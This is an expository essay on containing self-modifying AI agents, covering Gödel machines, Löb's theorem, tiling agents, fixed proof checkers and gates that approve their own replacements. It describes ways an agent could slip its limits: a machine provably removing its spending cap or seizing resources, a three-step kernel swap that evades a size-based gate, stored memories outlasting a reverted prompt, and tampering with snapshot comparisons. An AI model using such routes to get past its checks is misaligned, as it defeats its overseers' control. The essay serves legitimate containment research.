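Many agents can change their behavior without changing any code. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a long-running agent into five layers: the model's original training, the later training that shapes its manners and refusals, a written self-description it loads when it starts work, its stored memories, and any further changes to its weights. The table below gives Tallam's scores, from 0 to 1, for how visible and how reversible a change to each layer is. Tallam chose the scores as illustrations and did not measure them.

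| Layer | What a grammar can limit | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Little to limit, unless the agent can start a training run | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Later training | The same | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Self-description | Which fields exist and how long they are | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Memory | The number and format of entries | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Further weight changes | Which weights may change, and by how much | 0.15 | 0.10 |

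Changes to a self-description are easy to see and undo, since a person can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. A grammar can fix the fields of a self-description, but the model still interprets the words in them. Memory rules also leave the meaning of entries open. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* limits memory to roughly a dozen entries, so an agent with a full list has to merge or drop something before it can add a lesson. In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), an agent revises safety files between tasks and is told to change only the contents of five existing kinds of file, not the code that reads them. Both arrangements restrict where a lesson can be written, but neither prevents the agent from writing a lesson such as "the user prefers that you skip the confirmation step".

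Changes to weights are even harder to limit with a grammar. It could restrict updates to a small add-on component and cap their size, but nobody can read the numbers in an update as a statement about behaviour. Tallam also points out that, unlike a changed self-description, which alters the instructions, changed weights alter whatever interprets those instructions.

A grammar works best on an agent's tools and its workflow (how it divides up and orders its tasks), two parts that Tallam's list leaves out. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) counts both among the things that evolve, alongside the model and its memory. Tools are programs, so a language like L3M's can limit what they call. A workflow can be limited in the same way if it is written as a program or a fixed diagram.

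Tallam also tested whether undoing a visible change undoes its effects. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, began with a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and then sent the agent messages from users who wanted speed, which it could store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory. A larger model judged the agent's advice on five tasks, such as whether to release a hastily tested fix, and scored how strongly it showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was therefore

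(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This was a small experiment on one family of models, and it didn't include a comparison agent that kept the careful description throughout. Several of the messages asked the agent to put speed first, and one asked it to remember this. The comparison agent might have stored the same requests and shifted just as far, so the 0.68 may reflect obedience to users more than a lasting effect of the edited description. The cause makes little difference for containment, because either way the agent's stored memories kept its behaviour changed after the visible text was back to normal.

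Someone who reverses a bad prompt edit should therefore also reverse whatever the agent stored while the edit was in force. L3M makes this fairly easy because it keeps an agent's history in a log that only the runtime can write to. Rewinding the agent to an earlier point removes everything later from the model's input and restores files the agent changed through reversible actions, but it cannot undo a web request the agent has already sent.

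## The core axioms: what happens when a system can change its standard of proof

A wider grammar leaves more for the proposal check to catch, and that check relies on the core axioms. When the purchasing agent's price axiom changed from 20 to 10, its gate still worked as designed, yet it approved orders that broke the limit. One safeguard would be to let a system change its axioms only after it proves from the old ones that the change is good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine around this idea, but a theorem of mathematical logic makes the required proofs hard to find.

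### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The machine's entire memory at time t is a string of bits called the state, s(t). Fixed hardware computes each state from the previous one and the condition of the environment:

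s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Some stretches of the state have names. The variable *time* is a clock, x holds inputs, y holds outputs, and p is the software. At the start, p contains a problem solver, which deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. The machine's goal is to maximise a utility function u, typically the total reward r it can expect from now until its life ends at time T:

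u(s, Env) = E[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

The proof searcher reasons from six groups of axioms stored in p.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the state changes from one cycle to the next | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless a jump is due |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what computation and actions cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
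| Environment | How the surroundings may respond to outputs | The environment is an unknown but deterministic program |
| Uncertainty and strings | Probability theory, arithmetic and the handling of bit strings | The standard laws of probability |
| Initial state | What memory contained at the start, including p | Bits 7 to 9 of the first state were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The expected-reward formula above |

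The axioms therefore include a description of the program that stores them. Schmidhuber points out that this is no fundamental problem, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher tries many small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference, so they cannot add an invalid step. Another instruction records part of the memory's contents as a time-stamped theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at time 7,775,555. The machine therefore gains premises as it runs. A purchasing agent built this way could record that the supplier's latest message contains the number 10. To conclude that the supplier charges 10, it would also need an environment axiom linking messages to prices.

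### The target theorem and the switch

The small programs also write a candidate called *switchprog*, a program that would rewrite p. The searcher then needs a proof of the target theorem, which states that switching to this candidate yields more utility than continuing with the present software:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

Here t₁ is a moment in the near future. If the switchbit is 1, the machine runs *switchprog*; if it is 0, the current software keeps running and searching for other rewrites.

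The instruction *check* tests whether the last line of a proof has this form. If it does, and enough time remains before t₁, *check* sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*. That program may rewrite everything except the parts reserved for hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. It can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms, the utility function and *check* itself.

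Schmidhuber gives a simple case in which the proof is short. A machine earns reward by pressing a lever, but its problem solver has started a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 cycles, the set-up takes 900,000 of them, and each cycle allows one press worth 1 unit. If the machine switches at cycle 10,000 to a program that only presses the lever, it collects about 990,000 units. No rewrite found later could do better, because the lever program already earns the maximum in every cycle and waiting loses presses, so the proof doesn't need to list the alternatives.

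### What the optimality theorem promises

Similarly, Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 shows that every rewrite that passes the check is globally optimal, provided the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. "Globally optimal" here means that starting *switchprog* now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the option of waiting already includes everything the searcher might find later.

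The theorem also applies to chains of rewrites, because utility covers the rest of the machine's life. A proof that one rewrite is useful must therefore account for all the further rewrites it leads to. Critics asked whether the machine could adopt a bogus utility function with enormous rewards. Schmidhuber replied that it would first have to prove the switch useful according to its current utility function. The machine may also replace or extend its axioms, for example with theorems derived from them, to speed up later proofs.

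The Gödel machine can change all its core axioms at runtime, provided it has a proof. But the theorem doesn't guarantee containment.

The axioms may be consistent but false. The axiom "An item costs 10" passes a consistency test even if the supplier charges 20, because it contradicts no other axiom. The hardware axioms may also be wrong. Schmidhuber accepts that physical machines make errors and suggests that a realistic version of his Gödel machine would attach probabilities to its theorems. More generally, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is part of the world has to rely on a model small enough to fit inside that world.

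The utility function may also omit the containment limit. If the purchasing agent earns reward for every item delivered, removing its spending cap may well be a provable improvement, and a Gödel machine that found the proof would remove the cap. Schmidhuber mentions a machine with a 100-year lifetime that might spend 10 years building itself faster hardware from the resources around it. He presents this as an advantage of the design, which it would be if nobody else needed those resources.

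Adding a penalty to the utility function only partly solves this. A penalty of 1,000 for overspending won't prevent a plan that gains 5,000 by overspending. To hold at every step, a limit has to be a separate condition for accepting a rewrite.

The company might therefore replace the target theorem with a statement that the successor will never spend more than 100 a day. If the successor can approve its own rewrites, the machine's proof must then cover every rewrite the successor will ever approve.

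### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for "S proves A". It would be natural for a machine that reasons in S to accept □A → A for every statement A. This means that whatever S proves is true, a property called soundness. The logician Martin Löb showed that no consistent S can prove □A → A for every A.

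Löb's theorem states that if S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S already proves A. In symbols:

□(□A → A) → □A

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then A". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such sentences in arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation, which in a shortened form runs:

1. Assume that S proves □A → A.
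2. S proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), because of how ψ is built.
3. S proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □A). If there is a proof of ψ, line 2 turns it into a proof of □ψ → A, and adding a proof of □ψ gives a proof of A.
4. S proves □ψ → □□ψ. If a proof exists, S can check it and so prove that it exists.
5. From lines 3 and 4, S proves □ψ → □A. With line 1, it proves □ψ → A.
6. By line 2, □ψ → A is equivalent to ψ. So S proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
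7. From lines 5 and 6, S proves A.

If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A means that S never proves 0 = 1, so S is consistent. If S proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. S can still prove □A → A for some statements A, but only those it can already prove.

### An agent that builds a successor like itself

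In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI. They studied "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats.

Suppose an agent M₁ may perform an action only after proving in S that the action keeps the limit. It wants to switch on a faster successor, M₂, which follows the same rule and uses the same S. Switching on M₂ is itself an action, so M₁ has to prove that it keeps the limit. The obvious argument has three lines:

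1. M₂ performs an action only if S proves that the action keeps the limit.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. Therefore every action of M₂ keeps the limit.

M₁ can establish line 1 by reading M₂'s code. Line 2 requires □A → A for every statement A of the form "this action keeps the limit". By Löb's theorem, S proves □A → A only if it can prove A itself. M₁ would therefore have to prove that M₂'s possible actions are safe without relying on M₂'s proofs. If it could do that for all of them in advance, M₂ would be of little use.

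M₁ already acts on theorems of S, but it cannot prove in S that M₂ will be right to do the same. This is the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't show that M₂ is dangerous, and anyone outside the system who believes that S is sound can accept the three-line argument.

A Gödel machine has the same difficulty when it evaluates a slightly different proof searcher. It can't conclude that the new searcher will make only useful rewrites from the fact that the searcher will first prove them useful. A proof of the target theorem would cover all later rewrites, as Schmidhuber argues, but Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way of finding one. Some rewrites are still easy to justify: if the new searcher makes the same decisions at the same moments but uses less memory, the machine can compare the two programs without determining whether their theorems are true.

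Forum participants disagreed about how much the obstacle matters. One with experience in program verification objected that engineers prove things about programs by analysing the code, and that a system could restrict itself to rewrites simple enough to analyse. Another imagined an AI that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy. A flawless safety module vetoes any action, including an edit to the AI's code, that might lead to the button being pressed. The module would presumably let the AI replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, but the participant asked whether it would be unable to approve more significant improvements.

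A researcher working on the obstacle answered that analysing code works only for designs the analyst understands. The first AI has to certify a line of successors that may run to a millionth AI, which the 999,999th will design on principles the first couldn't follow. Only a general argument can cover the whole line, such as "each AI in the line builds only safe successors", and Löb's theorem blocks this kind of argument. The answer is convincing if each AI has to approve the next by its own reasoning, but a designer needn't set things up that way.

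### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem allows a system to prove that a weaker system is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₅ can complete the three-line argument for a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅'s axioms supply line 2. That successor can approve another that reasons in T₃, and so on down to T₀.

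The chain stops at T₀, because an agent with T₀ cannot use this argument to approve any successor with the full strength of arithmetic. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the end, and containment has to hold for an unlimited number of generations. Each agent can also prove less than the one before it. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not. A purchasing agent would rarely need such statements in its daily work, but it needs them to approve successors.

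Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain forever without letting any agent's axioms fall below a chosen strength. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls both constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he suspects is unavoidable without changing the problem.

### Sending every proof to the same checker

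A designer can remove the need for M₁ to show that M₂'s reasoning is reliable. Suppose a small program K lies outside the write perimeter. K contains the axioms and rules of S, and it allows an action only if it receives a complete proof in S that the action stays within the limit. M₁, M₂ and all later versions only supply the proofs.

When M₂ proposes an action, K checks that each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so it doesn't matter whether M₂ is brilliant, faulty or hostile. M₁ doesn't have to show that M₂ reasons well, as long as someone shows that M₂ can act only through K, which is a fact about how the machine is built.

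People outside the system then carry out the induction. At the start, K is in place and the limit holds. K allows only actions that keep the limit, and none of them can alter K, so the limit holds at every later step. This argument still assumes that whatever S proves is true, but only the people reasoning about the system need that assumption, and K never has to prove it. They can derive it from stronger axioms or accept it for the same reasons mathematicians accept arithmetic.

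K could also check changes to the code instead of individual actions. Each proof would then have to show that the new version stays within the limit for as long as it runs and doesn't modify K. It wouldn't have to cover later versions, because K would check those when they arrive. A daily spending limit can be checked one version at a time in this way, but a Gödel machine's goal can't. Its lifetime reward depends on all its later rewrites, so its target theorem has to account for all of them. A permanent checker is therefore better suited to containment than to the search for the best possible rewrite.

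Weaver, a mathematician, similarly suggests that the first agent can avoid the difficulty by forbidding the second to act and using it only as an assistant that proves theorems. For a machine that modifies itself, he adds, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The code that looks for proofs could then change freely, while the code that checks them and takes action stays the same.

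The drawback is that K needs complete proofs, which can be very long. Weaver describes a machine whose assistant reports that it has proved a statement. The machine can't act on the report, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. In a worse case, the machine has a short proof that a proof exists, but the proof itself is astronomically long. The designer can help by building K to accept a proof of "S proves A" wherever it would accept a proof of A. Anyone who believes S is sound has no reason to object. Ordinary proofs are less of a problem, since checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it.

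K's logic also can't improve. One forum participant proposed that every agent in a chain should use the same proof system, then immediately wondered whether this drawback was too severe. A safe change that has no proof in S can never be adopted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) therefore classifies updates that carry proofs for a fixed checker as a one-sided design, which gives up completeness for safety.

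The most practical drawback of fixing axioms is that those about the world can become false. If K's price axiom is fixed at 20 and the supplier raises its price to 25, K will keep approving batches of 5, and the company will spend 125 a day. Even if the agent learns the new price, it can't correct the axiom. A permanent checker should therefore contain as few axioms of this kind as possible. For example, a bank can cap payments without knowing what an item costs.

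### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Letting K accept "S proves A" in place of A leaves some problems unsolved. Weaver imagines a machine that proves "either A, or S proves A". Either half would justify the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either one separately. It might also prove, for each whole number n, that S proves A(n), yet be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Weaver shows that no consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can always close this gap, because it would then prove its own consistency.

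Weaver's alternative adds a predicate to the system, As(A), which means that A is assertible, or has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer As(A) from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from As(A). Adopting such a rule would mean affirming all proofs at once, including those that used the rule itself. He also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

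These restrictions keep self-reference harmless. For example, the system can refute the sentence "this sentence is not assertible", because if the sentence were true it would be assertible, which contradicts what the sentence states. But the refutation does not lead to a contradiction in the system, since the system can't infer that a sentence is true just because it is assertible.

The extended system, S′, can then prove a statement about all its own theorems:

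for every A, if S′ proves A, then As(A)

Löb's theorem would apply if the last term were A. With As(A) in its place, the machine can affirm its own reasoning in a weaker sense. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, As(A) permits it too. This rule lets a machine act on its assistant's report without seeing the proof. The either-or case also works, because each half implies As(A).

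The new rule lets the machine act on statements it can't convert into plain truths, so its reliability depends on the original axioms. Weaver proves that if S is sound, S′ never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. Consistency is not enough, as he shows by adding to arithmetic the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", which is false but leads to no contradiction. From these axioms, S′ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every statement is then assertible, so the machine has permission to do anything.

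A successor that acts on its own is harder to handle, because M₁ has to approve all its judgements in advance. Weaver gives each agent Mᵢ a quantity κᵢ and lets it act once it has proved that the action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over: it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The quantities satisfy

κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1

M₂ therefore needs one layer of assertibility fewer than M₁. When M₁ reasons about M₂'s proof, it adds the missing layer. M₁ can approve M₂, M₂ can approve M₃, and all use the same axioms.

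Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one for ever. But a proof uses only finitely many of these equations, and every finite set of them has a solution in whole numbers, so the system stays consistent as long as the κs never receive definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number.

This solution is ingenious, but M₁ proves only that the goal is assertible an indefinite number of times for M₂. It doesn't prove that M₂ will achieve the goal or, in the case of containment, that the limit will hold. People still have to make that inference, which requires believing that the axioms are sound. A permanent checker relies on the same belief and is much easier to build.

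### Logics that avoid the obstacle

Ahrenbach looks for a way out in logics of knowledge and belief, where □A means that an agent knows or believes A. Löb's theorem then follows from four conditions:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- If it believes both A and "if A, then B", it believes B.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.

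Ahrenbach shows that four well-known logics satisfy all of these, including S5 and KD45, the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Each of the four also assumes either that whatever the agent knows is true or that its beliefs are consistent. Combined with Löb's theorem, either of these harmless-looking assumptions implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

His paper presents two "Löb-safe" logics with different axioms. The second and fourth conditions belong to every logic of this general type, and he argues that any humanlike agent can understand self-referential sentences. The natural condition to give up is therefore the third, known as positive introspection.

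People might well lack positive introspection, since they don't always know what they believe. A gate that acts on proofs in ordinary arithmetic can't easily give it up, because a proof is a finite text and arithmetic can always verify that a given text is a proof (line 4 of the derivation above). So these logics may describe reflective agents better without removing the obstacle for a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Kumar instead studied reflection in HOL, a higher-order logic used in existing interactive theorem provers. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes assessments of their paper.

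### An endless chain of evaluators, or a fixed one

By 2013, Bas Steunebrink was trying to build an actual Gödel machine. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he argues that automated reasoning had matured enough for a machine to determine when, where and how to change itself.

The program that evaluates a rewrite is itself code. If the machine can rewrite that program too, something has to evaluate the new evaluator, and the chain appears to go on forever unless the designers keep one evaluator fixed. Perrier (2026) argues more generally in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that any self-modification needs some structure that the modification leaves unchanged.

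Software engineers face a similar choice. *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation* (Hickinbotham and Stepney, 2016) places programs that modify themselves at runtime between two extremes. Procedural reflection permits unlimited self-modification but leads to infinite recursion. Declarative reflection avoids the recursion by using measures chosen in advance to drive the changes, which limits what can change.

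In theory, Schmidhuber's machine needs no endless chain, because the old evaluator checks its replacement once, before the switch. That one check has to cover everything the replacement will later accept, and the Löbian obstacle makes this hard to do except in special cases.

More recent versions of the Gödel machine keep at least one component fixed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* restates the machine with its axioms and utility function supplied as read-only data. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the formal proof with a statistical certificate that a change improves a specified objective, and they limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. They show that, with high probability, utility never falls from one accepted version to the next, assuming the utility function itself doesn't change.

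*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge, partly because agents can learn to exploit a fixed test. But a new evaluator takes over only after the system has tested it against ground truth that doesn't depend on any of the evaluators.

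## The modification protocol: can the gate approve its own replacement?

A system with wider powers than the Red Queen Gödel Machine might also rewrite its gate, the test that new evaluators must pass. The current gate would then be used to test its own proposed replacement, and any replacement that passed would be used to test the next one.

In the appendix to their paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about programs that can rewrite everything about themselves. It is the same kind of theorem as the one in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, and they give the same advice, which is to enforce safety rules from outside the program. The advice is good, but the theorem behind it is weaker than it looks.

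### A program that rewrites its whole text

A program of this kind has to recover its own source code. It can't simply contain a copy, because a finite text can't contain all of itself and something else as well. It therefore consists of a body, which does the work, and a description of the body, stored as data. The body expands the description and puts the complete text back together. The body has three parts:

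- The kernel simulates programs, copies text and controls the order of events.
- The parameter block records which evaluator and which modifier to use, how long to simulate, and where execution starts.
- The payload is any other text the program carries.

In each round the program computes its successor:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here e is the current source code. The operation f_T simulates e for at most T steps, so the simulation always ends. The evaluator V turns the record of the simulation into a verdict, such as a score or a yes/no answer. The modifier M uses the verdict and e to write the new source code, e′. The old program then stops, and the computer runs e′.

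The theorem states that a finite series of rounds can lead from any starting program of this form to any source code. In the proof, the program goes through all possible payloads, shortest first, leaving the rest of its code unchanged, until the payload contains the exact text of the target. The last round installs the target using a modifier that ignores its input and always outputs that text. The theorem requires only that the number of rounds be finite. With an alphabet of two symbols, a target of 1,000 symbols would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds.

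### Replacing the kernel in three steps

The kernel is the hardest part to replace, because it is the part that carries out replacements. A running program that overwrites the instruction it is executing with arbitrary text will probably crash. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with three edits:

1. Install: the program writes the new kernel into its payload, where it is only data.
2. Delegate: the program changes the entry pointer, the number in the parameter block that determines where execution starts, so that the next version starts in the new kernel.
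3. Rewrite: the new kernel, now in control, overwrites the old one.

A single round that outputs a complete new text could do the same job. The advantage of the three edits is that each intermediate version is still a working program. This depends on the new kernel working, because it has to carry out the third edit.

This is sensible engineering, but a gate that checked only the size of edits might approve all three. The first edit adds text that doesn't run, and the third deletes code that no longer runs. Only the second changes what the program does, and it alters a single number. To detect that the second edit replaces the kernel, the gate has to follow the entry pointer to the code it points to.

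### Why an internal rule counts as a policy

Zhang and colleagues then apply the theorem to safety rules. For any part of the source code meant to hold such a rule, some series of rounds rewrites that part. The evaluator might veto every such change, but its own code is also part of the source, so some series of rounds rewrites the evaluator and removes the veto. They call this kind of protection "a policy, not a structural constraint", because the program can revoke it from within. The outside boundary they recommend could be an external runtime, hardware or an institution.

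They then call human and institutional oversight the natural boundary, and at present the only one. That doesn't follow from their own list, because a gate in read-only memory also lies outside the write perimeter, although people still have to decide what to put there.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows only that a path exists, and its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and hold that a stricter evaluator restricts the routes a system takes, but not the set of texts it could reach in principle.

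No single program in the model can reach every text, even in principle. The parameter block is part of the source code, so e determines M, V and T, and the formula produces exactly one successor. If a program's modifier always returns the old text, the program never changes. Many texts can't modify themselves, and a path that reaches one of them ends there, so it never reaches the others.

The proof gets around this by choosing a modifier to suit each target. It shows that every target can be reached by some program with the same kernel, and that the format puts no part of the body off limits. It leaves open whether a given program ever will, or even can, leave its limits.

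One version of the purchasing agent has a modifier that writes a new batch size from 0 to 5 and copies the rest of the program exactly, including the modifier itself. The agent outputs its complete text every time, so the output format doesn't protect the limit of 100 a day. The limit still holds because the first version has this modifier and every version that has it copies it into the next, so by induction the batch size never rises above 5. This guarantee doesn't need a gate outside the program, but it assumes that the processor runs the code correctly, that nothing else writes to the memory, and that the agent still places one order a day at a price of 20.

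This agent could revoke the limit only with a modifier that writes a different text, and it will never have one. The objection that such protection can be revoked from within therefore does not apply to this agent.

The reply is much stronger when a language model writes the edits, as it does in most of the systems people want to build. Nobody can prove that a language model will never write a particular edit, so safety depends on whatever examines the finished text. In the basic formula, the evaluator runs before the modifier, so nothing examines the finished text, and the modifier may ignore the evaluator's verdict. A designer can add a check on the finished text, but then the check, the code that calls it and the entry pointer all need protection.

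A gate inside the program can therefore remain effective, but the proof has to cover all the code that might overwrite or bypass it, and the system keeps producing more of that code. If the gate is outside the write perimeter, the proof has to cover only the gate and the boundary, however the rest of the system changes. This is a better reason to put the gate outside than the reachability theorem.

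Hiding the source code from the program would not be enough to protect the gate. Zhang and colleagues prove that a self-contained system that can compute any edit to itself while leaving everything else intact must hold a complete description of itself. Without that description, the program loses this general ability, but it can still overwrite a file it has never read. One careless write to the file that holds the gate would be enough to disable it.

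### Gates that accept only stricter gates

A designer who doesn't want to freeze the gate might let it accept a replacement only if the new gate is at least as strict. Write A(G) for the set of proposals that gate G accepts. Then G′ is at least as strict as G if

A(G′) ⊆ A(G)

which means that G would accept everything that G′ accepts. If all replacements meet this condition, then

A(Gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ A(G₁) ⊆ A(G₀)

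and no later gate accepts a proposal that the first would have rejected. If the first gate is sound, all the others are sound too, as long as the proposals that were safe at the start are still safe. (If the supplier raises its price, a batch of 5 may no longer be.)

Some ways of writing gates make it easier to prove that one gate is at least as strict as another. If the gates are thresholds, the proof only has to compare two numbers. For example, a gate that accepts batches of up to 4 is stricter than one that accepts batches of up to 5. If the gates can receive only a few dozen different inputs, a program can test both gates on every one. For gates of any complexity, the new gate can run the old one unchanged and then apply a further test, so that it accepts only what passes both. The system can keep adding tests this way, but every later gate will still run the original.

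For gates that check proofs, it can be enough to compare axioms, since a checker that drops some axioms and keeps the same rules of inference can't prove anything new. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) uses this idea to control an AI agent working on machine-checked proofs. After each round, the surrounding software accepts the result only if its axioms are a subset of the original ones. It also counts the places where the code assumes something without proof, and rejects the round if the count has gone up. The software takes a snapshot before the task and keeps it where the agent can't edit it, since otherwise the agent could pass a comparison by changing both sides. The axiom check looks for new names, so a different check is needed to catch an axiom that the agent has rewritten under its old name.

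It also matters whether the rule compares each new gate with the current one or the original. Suppose the purchasing agent tightens its threshold from 5 to 4 during a quiet week. If the rule uses the current gate, the agent can never go back to 5, and after enough quiet weeks it may not be able to buy anything. If the rule uses the original gate, the agent can return to 5 but never reach 6. This limit is just as safe, but the original gate must be stored where the agent can't alter it.

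### When only an identical gate will pass

No program can compare arbitrary gates correctly in every case, but the current gate can still reject any replacement that comes without a proof. Restricting the search also helps. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that exhaustive checking is a sound way to search for improvements if the system considers only a known, finite number of proposals and evaluates each within fixed bounds.

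Without proofs or restrictions, a gate can still always recognise one replacement as strict enough: an exact copy of itself. The rule then becomes "accept only an identical gate", which is equivalent to keeping the gate fixed. Something close to this happens if the designer also requires a new gate to accept every good proposal the old one accepted. For a sound gate, A(G′) must then equal A(G), so the gate may become faster or tidier but can never change a verdict.

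Gates that check proofs can avoid the same collapse despite Löb's theorem. An old gate can't show in general that whatever a new gate proves is true. To establish that the new gate is at least as strict, it only has to show that the old gate could have proved anything the new one proves. It can do this by showing how to translate any proof in the new format into the old one, without assuming that its own axioms are sound.

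*A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) makes the related point that a proof checker can be verified in its own logic, contrary to a common belief. The logic can't prove its own consistency, but whether a program correctly implements its rules is a separate question.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed for his doctoral thesis, is a working example of gates that approve other gates. As *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes, it starts with a verifier simple enough for a person to inspect. This verifier proves that a more powerful one is correct, the second does the same for a third, and after another dozen or so steps the current verifier is practical enough to prove the first one correct. The chain satisfies the strictness rule as long as each verifier accepts shorter proofs but no new theorems. In practice, later verifiers will approve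 more, because people can now write down proofs that used to be impossibly long, but they approve nothing that was unprovable at the start.

A chain of gates can preserve the soundness of the first gate, but the last step, in which the chain verifies its own beginning, can't guarantee that the first gate was sound. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a bug in a theorem prover might let it prove that it has no bugs, so people have to trust the first prover even if it has verified itself. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) raises the same objection to self-verifying programs, which people often propose as a way to end the infinite regress of verifiers.

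### Koch on judging by a changing standard

Two philosophical arguments seem to show that a system can't change all its rules, whatever its designers want. Koch argues that every determinate judgement of a modification needs a criterion that stays fixed while the judgement is made, a requirement he calls local evaluative closure.

Suppose a gate is adding up the cost of two orders of 4 items each, and the price axiom changes from 20 to 10 per item halfway through. The gate prices the first order at 80 and the second at 40, gets 120, and rejects the plan. The total should be 160 at the old price or 80 at the new one, so the gate has rejected the plan based on a total that neither price supports.

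The same problem arises when the proposal is to change the criterion. If the old criterion is used to approve the change, the new one depends on the old one for its approval. If another criterion is used, anyone who claims the change is safe has to say which one and how it relates to the old one. Koch describes three ways a criterion can still evolve. Contact with the environment may shift it without any decision. An agent may commit itself to an experience that will change its values in ways it can't foresee. A system that can be copied may try the new criterion on an isolated copy and judge the results by the old one. Only the last gives a gate much to examine before the change takes effect.

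### Perrier's commuting operations

Perrier claims that every self-modification leaves some structure unchanged. He means the part that makes the change, not the part that judges it, and this part has to stay as it is "at least for the duration of change". He calls it a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and defines it algebraically.

Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Putting on a hat and putting on gloves commute, but putting on socks and putting on shoes don't. Perrier represents a system's update as an operator U and measures how much the order matters for another operator X by the commutator:

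[U, X] = UX − XU

A supplement for U is any X for which this difference is zero.

For example, we can describe the purchasing agent by two numbers, its batch size and its spending cap, which start at (3, 100). Operation X keeps the cap and sets the batch size to 0. The table shows what happens with three different updates.

| Update | Update first, then X | X first, then update | Do they commute? |
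|---|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | (0, 100) | (0, 100) | Yes |
| Double the batch size and add the old batch size to the cap | (0, 103) | (0, 100) | No |
| Double the cap | (0, 200) | (0, 200) | Yes |

In the second case, the cap now depends on the batch size, and the commutator detects this. In the third case, the update doubles the cap but still commutes with X, because commuting requires only that the update handle the cap separately from the batch size. Perrier describes the supplement as the part of the system that the update does not change, but his formal condition is weaker than that. A containment limit needs the stronger condition, that the update leaves the limit unchanged.

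His main theorem concerns systems that describe themselves using their own tests. If an update changes the tests, updating and self-description generally also fail to commute, unless terms happen to cancel. A description made before the update and carried through it will differ from one made afterwards. The danger is that a new version may report that a limit is intact when its test for the limit has changed. The purchasing agent with the altered price axiom, for example, would report that it was within its limit while overspending. People who want to know whether the old limit still holds should therefore use the old test.

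### Fixed during a change and fixed for good

If Koch and Perrier are right, something stays fixed during each change, but it need not be the same thing every time, just as a walker always has a foot on the ground but moves both feet. Containment needs one thing to stay fixed through all the changes, and that doesn't follow from their claim.

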